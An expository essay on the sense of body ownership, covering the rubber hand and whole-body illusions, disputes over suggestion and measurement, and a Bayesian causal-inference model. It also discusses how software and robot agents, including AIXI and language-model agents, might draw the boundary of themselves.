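# Body ownership and the boundaries of artificial agents: what the experiments show

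## What it means to know where one's body ends

Body ownership is the perception that a limb, or a whole body, is one's own. Philosophers and neurologists wrote about it for most of the twentieth century, but it became a common subject of experiment only after 1998. That year, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported that people who watch a brush stroke a rubber hand while feeling matching strokes on their own hidden hand often come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have since studied how people, animals and machines work out which objects are part of their bodies, often by inducing mistakes. An artificial intelligence program that acts in the world can also make mistakes about which things are its own parts, its tools or its surroundings.

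Touch, proprioception and interoception have no receptor that detects whether a body part is one's own. Touch registers contact at the skin. Proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are without looking, uses receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints. Interoception is the sense of the body's inner state, such as heartbeat, pain or hunger. Sight has no such receptor either, since light from a hand reaches the eye in the same way whoever the hand belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bodily Awareness* (2011) recounts how the physicist Ernst Mach stepped onto a bus and mistook his own reflection, in a large mirror at the far end, for a shabby-looking schoolmaster.

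The inner senses reach only one's own body. Someone who feels their legs crossed cannot sensibly wonder whose legs they are, as they might if they saw a pair of crossed legs under a crowded table. But these senses do not settle where the body ends, because the brain blends them with sight, which often gives position more precisely, and the blend can go wrong. Some patients with brain damage also deny that a limb is theirs while still having sensations in it.

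The brain has to infer which signals belong together. In *Over my fake body*, Kilteni, Maselli and colleagues (2015) compare two cases. When a fist strikes a table, the sight of the blow and the jolt in the hand always come together because they have the same source. When someone in a park sees a dog and hears a bark from the same direction, the two probably belong together, but the bark could come from a second dog behind a tree. This ambiguity never arises with the real body, which makes ownership hard to study. Without cameras and screens, nobody can make a person see the blow and feel it at different times. Illusions solve this problem because the experimenter hides the real limb, shows a fake one, and can then vary the timing and position of what the participant sees and feels.

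### Ownership, agency and knowing a fact

The sense of agency is the perception that one is causing a movement or event. Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018), in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, illustrate ownership with the sentence "This is my hand" and agency with "It must have been me who just pressed this button." The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the patient feels the kicking leg as their own but did not decide to kick. A driver feels in control of the car without feeling it as a limb.

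In an experiment described by Braun and colleagues, Andreas Kalckert and Henrik Ehrsson used one apparatus to produce a feeling of ownership without control and a feeling of control without ownership. A thin rod joined the participant's hidden index finger to the finger of an artificial hand above it. If the experimenter moved the rod, participants could feel that the artificial hand was theirs without feeling that they moved it. If they moved the finger themselves but the artificial hand lay at an impossible angle, they felt that they controlled it but not that it was theirs. When the set-up allowed both feelings, each strengthened the other. *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* reports brain imaging consistent with these results, with largely distinct areas for the two feelings and one shared site in the dorsal premotor cortex, a region involved in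 preparing movements. Voluntary movement increased ownership in some experiments and made no difference in others, and Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt (2026), in *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, treat the relation between ownership and control as unresolved.

People know that their gall bladder is theirs, but they do not feel it as theirs in the way they feel a leg. Frédérique de Vignemont (2010), in *Embodiment, ownership and disownership*, uses this example from the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy to distinguish a judgement of ownership from a feeling of ownership. The two can conflict. Participants in the rubber hand experiment know that the hand is rubber but can still feel that it is theirs. Conversely, a patient described in 1938 how a hand could look right but feel foreign: "my eyes and my feelings don't agree".

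José Luis Bermúdez, among others, denies that there is a distinct feeling of this kind. He holds that the sense of ownership consists of ordinary sensations located in the body plus some fairly obvious judgements about it. The main difficulty for this view is that some patients feel touch in a limb they disown, though philosophers disagree about how much such cases prove. For machines, we can leave the question of feeling open and still distinguish a stated fact from a working perception. A robot could store a correct sentence about which arm is its own while its controller tracks a different arm.

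### What there is to go on

Three kinds of evidence recur throughout the research. One is coincidence in time and place, as when someone feels a touch on the hand at the moment and position where they see something touch it. The match is never exact. For example, a touch on the toe takes longer to reach the brain than the sight of that touch, so the brain has to tolerate some mismatch. The brain also doesn't merge everything that coincides. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts two cases. People who wear prism glasses come to feel their hand at the displaced position where they see it. Amputees whose phantom hand seems to occupy the same place as a solid object see the object and feel the hand there, but the two do not fuse.

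Acting provides another kind of evidence. Someone who has lost the pointer on a computer screen moves the mouse and looks for something that moves with it. They identify the pointer by contingency, which is how reliably an event follows one's own action compared with how often it happens anyway. In the comparator model, a standard account of how the brain does this, the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles, uses the copy to predict what the senses will register, and compares the prediction with what arrives. If the two match, the brain treats the movement as self-caused.

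Newborns already distinguish their own touch from other people's. Philippe Rochat and colleagues tested the rooting reflex, in which a baby turns towards a touch on the cheek, in infants one day and four weeks old. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) reports that the babies rooted almost three times more often to someone else's touch than to their own. They may have been tracking their own actions, since a baby who touches its own cheek has sent a motor command. But the baby also feels two touches at once, on the cheek and on the hand, and could be using that to tell the difference.

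The remaining kind of evidence is what a person already expects a body to be like. People expect to have two hands of roughly the usual shape, attached at the wrist and able to bend only so far. Such an expectation is called a prior, meaning how likely a person thinks something is before considering the present evidence. Researchers disagree about how much priors matter. Carrie Armel and Vilayanur Ramachandran argued that correlated sight and touch are enough, so that in principle any object could come to feel like part of the body. Manos Tsakiris proposed that an object must first fit a stored model of the body before the correlations count. Braun and colleagues find strong agreement that some stored model plays a part, but no agreement on how large that part is. A machine built without any prior about its own shape would have only the correlations as evidence.

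### Two ways of getting it wrong

False inclusion is counting something as part of oneself when it is not. The rubber hand is the standard case. False exclusion is failing to count something that is part of oneself. Its clearest human example is somatoparaphrenia, a condition that can follow damage to the right side of the brain, in which patients deny that one of their limbs, often the left hand, is theirs and attribute it to somebody else. *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership* gives two reasons why people and animals need to know their own bodies: to act on the world and to defend themselves. Someone who includes too much may flinch when a rubber hand is threatened, while someone who excludes too much may leave a real limb unused or unguarded.

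A person can be wrong about where their body ends only if there is a right answer. Anatomy provides one for a healthy human body, but the answer is less clear for an artificial limb. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two amputees whose prostheses sent sensation through a connection to their nerves. Both found the limb more natural and easier to control, and when the trial ended, one said that it "went back to being an attachment". That amputee was either leaving out a part of the body or correctly noticing that the prosthesis was not one, depending on what one wants the boundary for. Software has no anatomy, so anyone who says that a program has drawn its boundary wrongly has to say by what standard.

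### Agents made of software

The usual standard is the designer's diagram. In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, the diagram has two boxes, an agent and an environment. At each step the agent sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number measuring how well things are going. For a cleaning robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a point for each patch of dirt removed. Training changes the program so that it collects more reward over time.

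The theoretical extreme of this design is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers every program $q$ that could be its environment, taking in AIXI's actions and giving out observations and rewards. It keeps the programs that fit what has happened so far and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length, so shorter programs count more. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards, $r_k + \dots + r_m$. AIXI appears in this calculation only as the source of the actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions.

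No real program is fully separate from the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than the world she must model, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. A program like Emmy could drop a rock on its own head or rewrite its own code, to use two examples from *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*. Diagrams of an agent and its environment may show the reward as an arrow, but in a real machine the score reaches the learning agent through a physical or software path, called the reward channel, and something in the world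 can interfere with that path.

Putting the agent into its own model of the world does not by itself remove the difficulty. Suppose a program can take either five dollars or ten, and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five. To work out what would follow from taking the ten, it would ordinarily compute

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, A)}{P(A)},$$

where $A$ is taking the ten and $B$ is some result. But $P(A)$ is zero, so the answer is zero divided by zero, and the program has nothing to compare the five dollars with. Demski and Garrabrant trace the trouble to an agent that cannot separate itself from its environment. How bad this kind of trouble is remains partly open. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct way of embedding AIXI fails, and gives both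 positive and negative results for it.

The boundary is even harder to draw for a language-model agent. A language model is a program that computes what text is likely to follow a given stretch of text. In a language-model agent, software gives the model a task and runs it in steps. The model's output may include a request to use a tool, such as a web search, and the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model's earlier sentences, the user's instructions and a stranger's web page all end up in one sequence, with labels to tell them apart. It is also unclear whether the agent is the trained model, the running text, the files where it keeps notes, or all of these together with the tools. Several copies may also run at once. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this problem using two robots with the same code and the same experiences. One robot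 might think it controls both bodies or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

Robots are closer to animals, but still not very close. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) notes that roboticists routinely give robots proprioception but have done little work on interoception, and that few robots are fully covered in artificial skin. A robot therefore has less evidence than an infant for working out where its body ends.

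### Three meanings of "part of oneself"

Saying that a person or a program treats an object as part of itself can mean at least three things. The agent may include the object in its model of itself. The agent may act through the object, planning movements or steps with it as it would with its own limbs. Or the agent may protect the object as its own.

The human evidence gives good reason to separate these meanings. De Vignemont counts an object as embodied if the brain processes some of its properties in the way it processes the properties of the body, so an object can be embodied in some respects and not others. She sorts the tests for embodiment into spatial, motor and affective ones, which roughly match the three meanings, and finds that their results often disagree. People who see a needle go into "their" rubber hand sweat as if it threatened the real one, yet they report no control over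 the hand. Tools show nearly the reverse. After people use a long mechanical grabber, they move as if their arm had grown, but damage to the grabber does not usually alarm them as damage to an arm would, just as people will stir boiling soup with a spoon but not with their fingers.

| X is part of oneself in that... | A sign of it in people | A possible sign in an artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
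| it appears in the self-model | They misjudge where their hand is, or how long their arm is | The agent's description or internal map of itself includes X |
| it serves as a means of acting | They plan movements around its length and position | The agent routes its plans through X without treating X as an obstacle or a stranger |
| they protect it | Their skin conductance rises when something threatens it | The agent gives up reward or effort to keep X from harm |

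Of the three, protection may be the closest to ownership itself. De Vignemont has since argued for the bodyguard hypothesis, on which the sense of ownership marks out the one body that an organism must preserve to survive. The evidence is that people who report owning the rubber hand react more strongly to threats against it, while patients with somatoparaphrenia, who disown a limb, show no such reaction when something threatens that limb. Critics reply that people may guard a body because they already perceive it as theirs. If de Vignemont is right, a program with nothing at stake could model itself accurately and control its tools skilfully without owning anything in the sense that people own their hands.

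Protection is also the easiest of the three to misread. People react strongly to seeing someone else in pain, so a strong reaction does not show that they regard the injured hand as their own. People also protect things they don't consider part of their bodies, as when a carpenter locks up chisels at night. Similarly, an artificial agent may guard a server or a file only because its task requires it. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to make the object useless for the task and see whether the agent still guarded it.

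## The rubber hand illusion

In Botvinick and Cohen's experiment, each of the ten participants sat with their left arm resting on a table. The experimenters hid that arm behind a screen, laid a life-sized rubber model of a left hand and arm in front of the participant, and asked them to keep looking at it. For ten minutes, the experimenters used two small paintbrushes to stroke the rubber hand and the hidden hand together, matching the strokes as closely as they could.

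Participants then described the experience in their own words and agreed or disagreed with nine statements. Three described the illusion itself: feeling the touch where the brush met the rubber hand, feeling that this brush caused the touch, and feeling "as if the rubber hand were my hand". The other six described odder experiences, such as having an extra hand or feeling one's own hand turn "rubbery". Participants reported feeling the brush they saw, not the hidden one. Eight of the ten used words of ownership without prompting. One recalled "looking at the dummy hand thinking it was actually my own".

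Botvinick and Cohen had also built a small neural network to imitate how sight, touch and position sense combine. It led them to suspect that the felt position of the hand was changing so that sight and touch could agree. To test this, they ran a longer session and added measurements before and after it. With eyes closed, participants slid the right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with the left one. After synchronous brushing (strokes that matched in time), their reaches shifted an average of 23 mm towards the rubber hand. The shift was larger in people who said the illusion had lasted longer.

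A comparison group received asynchronous brushing, with a small delay between the two brushes. They reported the illusion for 7% of the session, compared with 42% in the synchronous group, and their reaches shifted 13 mm away from the rubber hand. Both groups saw the same hand and felt the same kind of brush, so the timing seemed to explain the result. But the two groups could also have had different expectations, and this possibility later became the main dispute in the field.

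### What the measures capture

Most researchers still use some or all of the nine statements, rated from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They often average the three illusion statements into one score. *The rubber hand illusion questionnaire* (Tosi, Kalckert and colleagues, 2024) points out that two of the three concern touch and only one concerns ownership, although researchers tend to use them interchangeably. People agree more readily with the statements about touch, so a group can have a high average score even if many of its members felt the brush on the rubber hand without feeling that the hand was theirs.

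Numbered scales are also hard to interpret because people rarely have partial feelings of ownership in daily life and may not know what a "1" should mean. Litwin, Kubik and Longo (2025), in *Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement*, instead asked volunteers to arrange pictures on a screen, putting similar experiences close together. The pictures stood for the rubber hand, an empty glove, normal bodily feeling, and unusual states such as a muscle cramp or a "dead" hand.

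In the 24 people analysed, the rubber hand felt much less like the empty glove after synchronous stroking than after asynchronous stroking, with average distances of 0.92 and 0.24 in the method's standardised units. But it did not come reliably closer to normal bodily feeling (0.80 against 0.85). For these volunteers, the rubber hand stopped feeling like a mere object but did not come to feel like an ordinary hand, so even the standard example of false inclusion may be partial.

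Botvinick and Cohen used the sliding finger to measure proprioceptive drift, a shift towards the fake hand in where people judge their hidden hand to be. Other researchers place a ruler over the hidden hand and ask for the number above the finger. They take drift as evidence that the illusion changes where people feel their body is, and not only what they say about it. The effect can be small. For *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion* (2020), Lush, Botan and colleagues placed the two hands 20 cm apart. In their control group of 124 people, average drift was 0.93 cm after synchronous stroking and 0.38 cm after asynchronous stroking. Timing changed the questionnaire scores by 0.89 standard deviations but drift by only 0.20.

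Drift can also occur without the illusion. Shibuya, Unenaka and Ohki (2021), in *Predictability of Delayed Visual Feedback Under Rubber Hand Illusion Modulates Localization*, showed people video of a fake hand with delays of 80 to 680 milliseconds and found significant drift without ownership. Litwin, Zybura and Motyka (2020), in *Tactile information counteracts the attenuation of rubber hand illusion*, note that many experiments find no correlation between drift and ratings. They suggest that the brain separately works out which things are parts of the body and where those parts are. Touch helps with the first task, while the second depends on sight and proprioception. Frisco et al. (2026) still describe the relation between ownership and felt location as debated.

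Another test measures fear by bringing a knife, syringe or hammer towards the rubber hand and recording skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. People may startle at a hammer even without the illusion, so researchers compare responses to the same threat after synchronous and asynchronous stroking. Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, review the evidence that the response is stronger after synchronous stroking, and conclude that the defensive system treats the rubber hand as the person's own. This test comes closest to measuring whether people would protect the rubber hand, but it records only arousal and doesn't require participants to give anything up to keep the hand safe.

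Skin temperature has proved less dependable. Lorimer Moseley and colleagues reported in 2008 that the hidden hand cooled slightly during the illusion, as if the body had begun to neglect it, but later experimenters did not find consistent cooling. The idea particularly interested pain researchers. A post by the International Association for the Study of Pain describes using the illusion as a model of some chronic pain because it can reproduce changes in blood flow and touch processing.

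Slater and Ehrsson also describe tests that measure speed and movement. People normally detect a touch on a finger faster if a light appears at the same finger than if it appears at another one. During the illusion, lights on the rubber hand have a similar effect on touches to the hidden hand. The illusion can also bias where people point, so the brain's systems for planning movement seem to use the altered position. During synchronous stroking, brain scans show more activity in the premotor cortex and in parietal areas that combine the senses, and people with a larger increase tend to report a stronger illusion.

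### How much mismatch the illusion survives

Most people who feel the illusion start to feel it within about 10 to 15 seconds. It weakens as the delay between the two brushes increases. Shimada, Fukuda and Hiraki (2009), in *Rubber Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, used video to delay what participants saw and found a significantly stronger illusion with delays under 300 milliseconds than with longer ones. Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, reviewed this and similar work and describe the illusion as weakening gradually until it is lost somewhere beyond 200 to 300 milliseconds.

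People differ in how much delay they tolerate, and those who are better at noticing a mismatch in timing between sight and touch tend to tolerate less. The alpha rhythm, electrical brain activity that repeats roughly ten times a second, may contribute to these differences. In research announced by Karolinska Institutet (2026), Mariano D'Angelo and colleagues linked the frequency of this rhythm over the parietal cortex to how the brain combines bodily signals over time, and so to how people perceive their own bodies.

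A delay can also weaken ownership of a real limb. In experiments described by Kannape (2018), participants wore a head-mounted display that showed their own arm from the usual viewpoint. When the display showed a touch on the arm 400 milliseconds after it happened, they reported significantly less ownership of the arm. The same dependence on timing can therefore make people feel that a rubber hand is theirs, or that their own arm is slightly less so.

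The distance between the real hand and the rubber hand matters less than one might expect. Experimenters have found that the illusion is weaker when the hands are more than about 30 cm apart, though at that range the rubber hand may also look implausibly placed. To study shorter distances, Litwin, Zybura and Motyka moved each of 58 participants' hidden hands, too slowly for them to notice, to 8 or 24 cm from the rubber hand. The participants then either only looked at the rubber hand, felt regular strokes on one finger, or felt irregular strokes of varying length on three fingers in random order.

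The longer distance weakened the illusion when there was no touch or only the regular strokes. With the irregular strokes, the illusion was about as vivid at 24 cm as at 8 cm. An irregular pattern is unlikely to match by chance, so a match is better evidence that the seen and felt touches have one source. The same reasoning underlies the Bayesian model in the next section. It also predicts that machines that work out their own boundaries from correlations should be misled more easily by a match with a complex, unpredictable outside signal than by a match with a simple rhythm.

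In the same experiment, Litwin, Zybura and Motyka found no relation in any condition between how precisely people sense the position of their elbow and how strongly they feel the illusion. This went against another prediction, that people with a more precise sense should feel a weaker illusion because they can more easily notice that the rubber hand is in the wrong place.

Posture and handedness also matter, though less rigidly than researchers once thought. In Kalckert and Ehrsson's moving-hand experiment, people did not feel that a hand at an impossible angle was theirs. But Christos, Mulholland and colleagues (2025), in *The curious transference of sensations in the 'mismatched-palm' rubber hand illusion*, produced the illusion despite mismatches in handedness, posture and the location of touch. Their participants watched someone touch the palm of a left rubber hand while feeling touches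 on the back of their hidden right hand. They reported feeling both the misplaced touch and ownership of the rubber hand.

Studies disagree on whether the object must look like a hand. Tsakiris and colleagues found that the illusion fails with a wooden stick, and even with wood carved to look somewhat like a hand, which supports Tsakiris's idea of a stored body model. But Armel and Ramachandran reported that stroking a bare tabletop in time with a hidden hand could make people feel touch in the table and sweat when something "hurt" it. These responses were weaker when people could also see their real hand, which the researchers took as evidence against simple conditioning.

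An added body part seems to need less resemblance to a real one than a replacement does. In the sixth finger illusion, people look into a mirror that shows one hand where their other, hidden hand should be. The experimenter strokes the outer edge of the hidden little finger while stroking the empty space beside the little finger in the mirror, and many people feel an extra finger there. Other researchers have produced the effect with a pen in that space.

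Blood, Cadete and Longo (2026), in *Embodying the other using the sixth finger illusion*, used a living person's little finger instead. A volunteer sat beside each of 20 participants and laid a hand next to theirs, palm down in one condition and palm up in another. In both, participants reported strong ownership of the volunteer's finger, even though it was visibly attached to someone else. But Blood and colleagues asked whose body the extra finger belonged to only if a participant had already reported feeling one, so the answers describe only the people in whom the illusion worked.

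Resemblance to a hand does not predict the results on its own, because a carved wooden hand resembles a real hand more than empty space does. The results may differ because the wooden hand conflicts with how a person expects a hand to look, while empty space shows nothing that conflicts with that expectation.

### Whole bodies

In 2007, two groups used cameras and head-mounted displays to extend the method to the whole body. Bigna Lenggenhager and colleagues filmed participants from behind and showed them the picture live, so they saw their own backs a short distance in front of them. An experimenter stroked each participant's real back while the participant watched the strokes on the back ahead. When the strokes they saw and felt were synchronous, participants tended to identify with the body in front. The experimenters then covered the participants' eyes, moved them and asked them to return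 to where they had been standing. Participants went too far forward, towards the body they had seen.

In the same year, Ehrsson also placed cameras behind participants but touched them on the chest, out of view. At the same time, they saw a rod move towards a point just below the cameras, where a viewer's chest would be. They reported sitting behind their own body and watching it as if it were someone else's. A hammer swung at that empty point raised their skin conductance. Their sense of where they were shifted towards the cameras, whereas Lenggenhager's participants had shifted towards the body they saw. The direction of the shift depended on whether the touch seemed to happen to the visible body or to an unseen one behind it.

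In 2008, Valeria Petkova and Ehrsson mounted cameras on a mannequin's head, pointing down, so that participants who looked down saw the mannequin's body from a natural viewpoint, in place of their own. Touching both bodies at the same time made the mannequin's body feel like theirs, and a knife near it then produced a stronger skin response than it did after asynchronous touches. When a living person replaced the mannequin, participants felt that they had swapped bodies with that person. According to Slater and Ehrsson, whole-body illusions depend on timing and position much as the rubber hand illusion does.

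Later experimenters looked for effects on thought as well as perception. Slater and Ehrsson list changes in unconscious racial bias after people take on a virtual body with a different skin tone, and changes in how people describe themselves after taking on a friend's body. These results need more caution than the basic illusion. In a well-known experiment, adults who felt that they had the body of a four-year-old overestimated the sizes of objects. But the sample was too small for a firm conclusion, and the experimenters did not control for participants' guesses about how they were expected to respond.

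### The dispute over suggestion

Asynchronous stroking is not a fair control for synchronous stroking, because people expect different things from the two. Reader (2022), in *What Do Participants Expect to Experience in the Rubber Hand Illusion?*, showed videos of both procedures to 58 people who had never heard of the illusion. Of these, 72% expected the illusion more strongly from the synchronous version. For that version, 97% rated the three illusion statements higher than the control statements.

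The questionnaire seems to create some of these expectations. Of the 36 people who watched the synchronous video first, only 8 (22%) wrote, before seeing the questionnaire, that they would expect the hand to feel like theirs. The other 22 first watched the asynchronous video and answered its questionnaire, and 13 of them (59%) then expected ownership from the synchronous video. In Botvinick and Cohen's original experiment, eight of ten people described ownership in their own words after the real procedure. The sample was small, and participants may have seen the nine statements on the same form. Still, a far larger share of them mentioned ownership than of Reader's participants who had not yet seen any questions.

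Lush and colleagues argue that expectations can change what people experience, not only what they report. Some people can produce an experience that fits what a situation seems to call for without noticing that they are doing so, an ability the researchers call phenomenological control. Hypnotists rely on this ability. When a hypnotist suggests that an arm cannot move, a highly hypnotisable person finds that it will not move and does not feel that they are pretending. If the rubber hand illusion arises in the same way, more hypnotisable people should report it more strongly.

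To test this, Lush and colleagues measured hypnotisability in 353 students on a scale from 0 to 5 and gave each student one minute of synchronous stroking and one minute of asynchronous stroking. The students first heard a recording that explained the illusion. The researchers told one group to expect the illusion from synchronous stroking, told another to expect it from asynchronous stroking, and gave the control group no hint about timing. In the table, the first three rows come from the control group and the last two from the whole sample.

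| Lush and colleagues' measurements | Synchronous stroking | Asynchronous stroking |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation beforehand (−3 to +3) | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Average of the three illusion statements (−3 to +3) | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Drift towards the rubber hand | 0.93 cm | 0.38 cm |
| Rise in the statement score per point of hypnotisability | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Rise in drift per point of hypnotisability | 0.58 cm | No clear relation |

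More hypnotisable students reported a stronger illusion. Hypnotisability accounted for about 9% of the variation in illusion scores after synchronous stroking and 2% of the variation in drift. Lush and colleagues also hoped to show that expectation causes the illusion, so they told some students to expect it from asynchronous stroking, but those students mostly did not believe this. Expectations barely changed, so the comparison between the groups was inconclusive.

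The original plan had also specified a different measure, the gap between each person's synchronous and asynchronous scores. In the control group, Lush and colleagues found no evidence either way on whether hypnotisability affected this gap. They then analysed the synchronous scores alone, arguing that most influential experiments on the illusion had done so.

Ehrsson and colleagues reanalysed the data and came to the opposite conclusion. Across all 353 students, the data were 5.7 times more likely if hypnotisability was unrelated to the difference in scores than if it was related. Even the least hypnotisable quarter reported the illusion after synchronous stroking and gave clearly lower scores after asynchronous stroking. Hypnotisability also predicted agreement with a control statement about a visual hallucination, and Ehrsson and colleagues took this as a sign that hypnotisability affects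 answers in general, not this illusion in particular. They also pointed out that the three groups did not differ in the size of the illusion, but this argument is weak because the instructions had hardly changed what anyone expected.

Slater and Ehrsson fitted a straight line to the scores from each kind of stroking. If $h$ is a person's hypnotisability, the predicted scores are

$$\text{synchronous} = 0.33 + 0.58\,h, \qquad \text{asynchronous} = -1.47 + 0.68\,h.$$

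The lines are nearly parallel, and the synchronous one is higher throughout the range. At the average hypnotisability of about 1.6, the predicted scores are 1.3 for synchronous stroking and −0.4 for asynchronous stroking. A person would have to score almost three points higher on the five-point hypnotisability scale for that alone to make up the difference. Slater and Ehrsson reached the same conclusion with another model, suited to scores with fixed limits. In their comparison, the timing of the strokes mattered two to three times as much as the other factors, and expectation contributed almost nothing.

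Lush and Seth (2022), in *Reply to: No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, argue that they and Ehrsson and colleagues disagree about how to interpret the data, not about the data. Participants expected a stronger illusion from synchronous stroking, whether or not they were hypnotisable. Those who can produce the expected experience may do so, while others may only report it. Both groups would show the same difference between conditions, so hypnotisability would not predict its size. This explanation fits the data, but it makes the role of suggestion harder to test, because the same data would fit an illusion that does not depend on suggestion.

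The students' expectations could explain roughly a quarter of the difference that the control group reported. Across the sample, each extra point of expectation went with a rise of 0.33 points in the synchronous score. The control group expected the illusion 1.3 points more strongly from synchronous stroking, which would account for about 0.4 points of their 1.6-point difference. The true share could be larger, because a single rating is a crude measure of expectation.

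Lush and Seth have a stronger case about ownership in particular. On average, the students rated their agreement with the two statements about touch at 1.9 and 1.2, but with the statement that the rubber hand felt like theirs at only 0.7. The fitted line predicts an ownership score of at least 1 only for the most hypnotisable 31%. Only the students who had the asynchronous session first agreed, on average, with the ownership statement. By the synchronous session they had already read the questions, as had the people in Reader's experiment whose expectations rose.

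The argument also extends to the physical measures, which suggestion could affect even though they involve no questionnaire. Lush and Seth report that people expect more drift and a stronger skin response after synchronous stroking, as experimenters do. Scientific American's *Hypnosis Experts Cast Doubt on Famous Psychological Experiments* quotes Lush calling the usual control conditions "completely invalid". It also quotes Patrick Haggard, who has used the illusion in his research and welcomed the challenge but did not endorse so strong a conclusion.

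The effect of small delays is the best evidence against the expectation explanation. For expectation to explain it, people would have to expect a slightly weaker illusion with each small increase in delay, and to lose it at about the point where the brain stops combining sight and touch. Lush and Seth reply that finer measurements could suffer from the same problem, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Signal detection methods can at least separate a change in perception from bias, a change in willingness to answer in a certain way. Lanfranco, Chancel and Ehrsson (2024), in *Texture congruence modulates perceptual bias but not sensitivity to visuotactile stimulation*, used them and found that matching the texture of the seen and felt touches altered only bias. On an ordinary questionnaire, this might have looked like a stronger illusion.

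Animal experiments are another way to reduce the problem of expectation, since a mouse is unlikely to guess the experimenter's hypothesis. *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* (2025) reports that mice shifted their pupils further towards a threatened artificial limb after synchronous stroking than after asynchronous stroking. This result makes it harder to attribute every such response to expectation, though it does not show that mice feel ownership.

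The timing of the stroking therefore still matters, because people report a stronger illusion and drift further when it is synchronous, including in Lush and colleagues' own data. The usual explanation, that the brain combines signals that match, is still better supported, though expectation adds to the effect by an uncertain amount. The evidence for the popular claim that most people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs is weaker than the evidence that they feel touch in the wrong place. Expectation will be harder to rule out in any comparable test on a language model, because the model may have learned from published descriptions exactly what participants are supposed to say.

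*Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* describes a planned direct test of the two explanations. People in the top 10% for phenomenological control will undergo the usual procedure, then repeat it with a suggestion that the effect of timing will reverse. If asynchronous stroking then produces the stronger illusion, suggestion can override the match between sight and touch, at least in the people most open to it. The published abstract still has blanks where the results will go.

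## How the brain may work out that a hand is its own

A theory of body ownership should explain how much delay between a seen and a felt touch a person will accept and still feel that a hand is theirs, and what would change that amount. The most developed answer treats ownership as causal inference, in which the brain works out whether the two touches come from one source or two. On this account, a person experiences the hand on the table as their own if the brain infers one source, and as only an object if it infers two.

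Earlier researchers had tested this idea on group averages, or on errors in reaching, which may reflect how the brain guides the arm rather than whether the hand feels like one's own. In *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership* (2022), Marie Chancel, Henrik Ehrsson and Wei Ji Ma instead fitted a causal-inference model to each participant's reports of ownership.

### Taps, delays and poor vision

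Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma recruited 18 people and first tested each of them on the ordinary illusion. They kept the 15 whose average rating of the illusion statements was above 1 and more than 1 point higher than their average rating of the control statements. About a fifth to a quarter of people do not report a clear illusion, and they tend to answer at random in tasks like this one. The results therefore describe people who feel the illusion readily.

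In the main experiment, one robot arm tapped the index finger of a rubber hand while another tapped the participant's hidden right index finger, six times each over 12 seconds. The taps were either simultaneous or came 150, 300 or 500 milliseconds earlier or later on the rubber hand. To make the rubber hand and the robot harder to see, augmented-reality glasses turned pixels white at random, with a probability of 0, 30 or 50% from one frame to the next. After each trial, participants answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the rubber hand had felt like their own, then wiggled their fingers to break the illusion. Each person made 252 judgements, 12 for each combination of the seven timings and three noise levels.

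| Visual noise | "Yes" when taps coincided | "Yes" when the rubber hand was 500 ms ahead | "Yes" when it was 500 ms behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 13% | 10% |
| 30% | 96% | 21% | 18% |
| 50% | 95% | 26% | 29% |

Across the noise levels, participants said "yes" on 94% of trials when the taps coincided and on about 20% when they were half a second apart. More visual noise made participants more tolerant of delay, so they said "yes" more often overall. When the researchers described the task at conferences and seminars, most of their colleagues had expected the noise to weaken the illusion.

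### Deriving the cut-off

In the model, an observer uses a single uncertain measurement to decide whether the seen and felt taps have one source or two. The real delay between the taps is $s$, and the delay the observer senses is $x$. The two differ by a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Noisier vision makes $\sigma$ larger.

If there is only one hand, the real delay is zero, and the measured delay $x$ differs from zero only through sensory error, which has variance $\sigma^2$. If there are two sources, the model gives the real delay a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, so $x$ has the larger variance $\sigma_s^2+\sigma^2$. A small measured delay is therefore more likely with one hand, and a large one with two sources.

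The observer also has a prior, $p$, the probability of a single source before any taps arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the measurement. In logarithms, the odds in favour of one hand are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{one}\mid x)}{P(\text{two}\mid x)}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_s^2+\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}-\frac{x^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma^2(\sigma_s^2+\sigma^2)}.$$

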